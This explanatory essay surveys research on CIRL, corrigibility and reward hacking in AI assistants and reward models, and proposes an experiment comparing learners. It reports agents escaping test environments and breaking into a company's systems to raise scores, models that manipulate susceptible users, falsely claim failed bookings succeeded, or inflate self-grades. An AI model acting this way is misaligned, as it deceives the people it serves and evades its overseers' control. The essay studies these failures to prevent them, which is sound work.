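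Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. In simulation, the new assistant reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitation-trained one reduced them only to 241. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Supporters of CIRL predict this behaviour, since the correction is evidence about the goal.

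A correction can also fail to change the machine's mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates this with another building task, in which a person and a robot start from a stack of two blocks and each add one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that the person ignores its reactions and chooses at random between equally good moves. Someone who wants the wide shape would always build at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability *b* that the person wants the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to

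2b / (1 + b)

With *b* = 0.25, the probability rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person builds on top, the robot builds at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Someone who wants the wide shape can't get it by either move. The same happens whenever *b* is below 1/3, even if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes.

The robot can fix this by expecting the person to consider how it will react. A block on top would convince the ordinary robot that the shape is tall, while a block at the side would leave it less sure, and so more likely to choose the wrong reply if it sometimes makes random errors. With *b* = 0.25 and β = 1 for the robot, someone who wants the tall shape can expect a reward of 1.76 from building on top and 1.20 from building at the side. They should build on top, so a robot that expects this will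 be certain that a block at the side means the wide shape. The paper proves that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward.

These results were calculated without human participants. If people built the way the ordinary robot assumes, the improved robot would complete the wrong shape in 37.5% of games when *b* = 0.25, compared with 25% for the ordinary one. The improved robot's advantage is that people who learn the signals can get either shape.

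Neither study tested for reward hacking or manipulation. The Minecraft assistant had little opportunity for either, since it couldn't send messages or alter the blueprint, and its reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion. *AssistanceZero* suggests training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way could still gain reward by fooling the judge, whose verdict would be a proxy reward, though it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user.

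### Learning to please particular users

Reward hacking still occurs in today's AI agents. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside isolated test environments reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher test score. The case shows how serious reward hacking can be, but not whether CIRL would prevent it, because these were not CIRL agents.

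When the reward is human approval, a system can learn to treat people differently according to how easily they approve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and only 2% would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify these users from details of their background and encouraged the harmful behaviour in them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

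In another setting, the model tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, much as the assistant in Lang and colleagues' analysis learned to hide error messages. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

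Adding ordinary safety data also did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so developers who relied on those tests might have thought they had fixed the problem. The models' written reasoning was no more reliable for detecting the problem, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

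The users were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The trained models were also rewarded directly for approval. A CIRL machine wouldn't be, but it could still harm the same 2% if its human model assumed that everyone's approval was equally reliable. The human model would be right about the other 98%, but the machine would treat a susceptible user's thumbs-up as evidence that the advice suited them.

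### Feedback that the system can't influence

Supporters of CIRL argue that a machine has no reason to falsify a signal that doesn't determine its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* comes close to a direct test of this. Two small language models performed tasks and graded their own answers. In one version of the experiment, the grade was the reward. The other version differed only in that the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

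The effect was largest when the models summarised news articles. When one model's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.55 under the external reward. The external reward reduced the gap to about zero or below on arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive.

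Breaking the link between grade and reward therefore removed much of the exaggeration, as the argument for CIRL predicts. The remaining gap in the summaries came from overconfidence, for which the model received no reward. A learner that trusted those grades would still be misled, just as steam misled Everitt's robot even though the robot had no incentive to deceive itself. The experiment also relied on an external measure of accuracy, and designers have no such measure of what people want.

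In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to human feedback. When someone rates a shopping assistant immediately after talking to it, the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. Their method simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs before collecting a rating. What the assistant says can affect which product the customer chooses, but not whether that product meets their needs in the simulation. An assistant that falsely claims a television is 8K will therefore get a bad rating once the simulated customer sees the picture.

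During training, language models simulated the customers and the outcomes. With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with the trained assistants, half with each kind. A decision scored −1 if the product didn't meet the stated requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, and less if a cheaper one was also suitable.

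| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, although one had led them to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that immediate approval is a proxy reward that systems can exploit. The remedy is to correct customers' false beliefs before asking for the rating, which doesn't require a model of those beliefs.

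Hindsight works here because the customer's requirement is fixed before the conversation starts. It wouldn't help if the system changed what the person wanted. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how a rating given afterwards can reward a system for influencing the user who gives it. Bob would also rate the system highly in hindsight once it had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Liang and colleagues add that simple simulations may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

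### Removing the wrong causes of approval

Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If long or flattering answers tend to get better ratings, the reward model may learn to reward length and flattery themselves. Another approach, causal reward modeling, keeps the original ratings but tries to prevent this by working out which features of an answer should count.

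In the version by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, designers name a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length. Ideally, changing only that feature would leave the score unchanged. Testing this would require pairs of answers that differ in nothing else, which are hard to create, so the researchers impose a weaker condition. They sort answers into groups by the feature and train the reward model to minimise

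prediction error + λ · Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′)

The sum runs over pairs of groups. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a reward model could satisfy it by, for example, favouring long answers about history and short answers about physics.

To test the method, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of the questions. A penalty across all the training answers reduced this to 63%, and separate penalties for preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 20%. The user's suggested answer in these questions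 was correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce a model's use of a learned phrase, but not that it stops the model from agreeing with something false.

Removing a feature can also remove useful information. In another experiment, the researchers selected film reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic, such as music. Separate penalties reduced the resulting bias the most but lowered the trained models' accuracy from about 74% to about 59%. The single penalty raised accuracy to about 88% but left more of the bias.

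Designers can't list every feature that a system might exploit, so Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, let the reward model find them. They split the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only the first. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation until that network fails. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation, and a penalty limits how much information the first part can hold.

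A different phrase, again planted mostly in preferred answers in the training data, made an ordinary reward model 11.4 percentage points less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred. The new reward model lost 1.7 points. It also gave almost the same average score to long and short solutions to mathematics problems. A language model trained with it solved 74% of the problems in two standard tests, compared with 68% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. A third reward model, which filters out information without separating it into two parts, led to clear reward hacking. Its predicted reward diverged sharply from actual performance, and the language model solved 48% of the problems after training, down from 67% before.

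The new reward model still made many exploitable errors. On unfamiliar conversations without the planted phrase, it disagreed with people's preferences in 38% of comparisons, versus 40% for the ordinary model. When the phrase was present, its accuracy on one set of conversations was 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

A more basic limit is that the first part of the representation keeps whatever predicts people's preferences. If people really do prefer flattering answers, flattery helps cause their approval, and nothing in the method removes it. Someone has to decide that approval won by flattery is a mistake, which is one of Mindermann and Armstrong's normative assumptions. Causal reward models carry out only a small part of the cause-modelling proposals, because they model which features of an answer affect a rating but not the beliefs, plans and biases of the person who gives it.

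Developers can also search for the errors that remain. Formenti and colleagues train two language models against each other, using a group of preference models to compare their answers. One writes an answer that the group should agree on, and the other writes an alternative that makes the group disagree as much as possible about which is better. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, this method found more comparisons where the group's average preference was the reverse of the judge's. Developers could send such comparisons to people for labelling. Because the search relies on disagreement, it will tend to miss errors that the whole group shares, such as one learned from raters who were all misled in the same way.

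### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a CIRL learner and a cause-modelling learner on the same task with the same fallible people and measures how much each learner exploits them. *AssistanceZero* comes closest because it compares several human models in one assistance game. But none of those models explicitly represents beliefs or biases, and the assistant had almost no way to exploit anyone.

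Liang and colleagues' shop would be a good place to run the experiment because real people make mistakes there, and researchers can measure success against the stated requirement instead of relying on approval. The assistant could be allowed to leave out a product's flaw, which is a simple form of the observation interference that Emmons and colleagues studied.

The two learners should interpret a customer's satisfaction differently. Suppose half of all customers need an 8K screen, the television doesn't have one, and the assistant doesn't mention this. Because customers don't know the screen isn't 8K, 90% are satisfied straight after the conversation, whether they need 8K or not. A CIRL learner that assumes customers know all the facts expects 90% of those who don't need 8K to be satisfied, and 10% of those who do. When a customer is satisfied, this learner raises its probability that the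 customer doesn't need 8K from 50% to 90%. A learner that models what the customer believes leaves the probability at 50%, and has a reason to mention that the screen isn't 8K.

Researchers could subtract a small amount of reward whenever the assistant leaves out the flaw, to test whether it does so to gain approval or by mistake. A system that maximises immediate approval would still leave out the flaw if the better rating outweighed the penalty. The CIRL learner would mention the flaw, because it treats the customer as already knowing about it and so gains nothing by staying silent.

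The experiment would also need customers who complain justifiably about a product the assistant predicts will suit them. A cause-modelling learner can treat a complaint as a mistake, as the machine did when it inferred that Mara was embarrassed about drinking coffee. So researchers should count how often each learner dismisses a valid complaint, as well as how often it is misled by mistaken approval.
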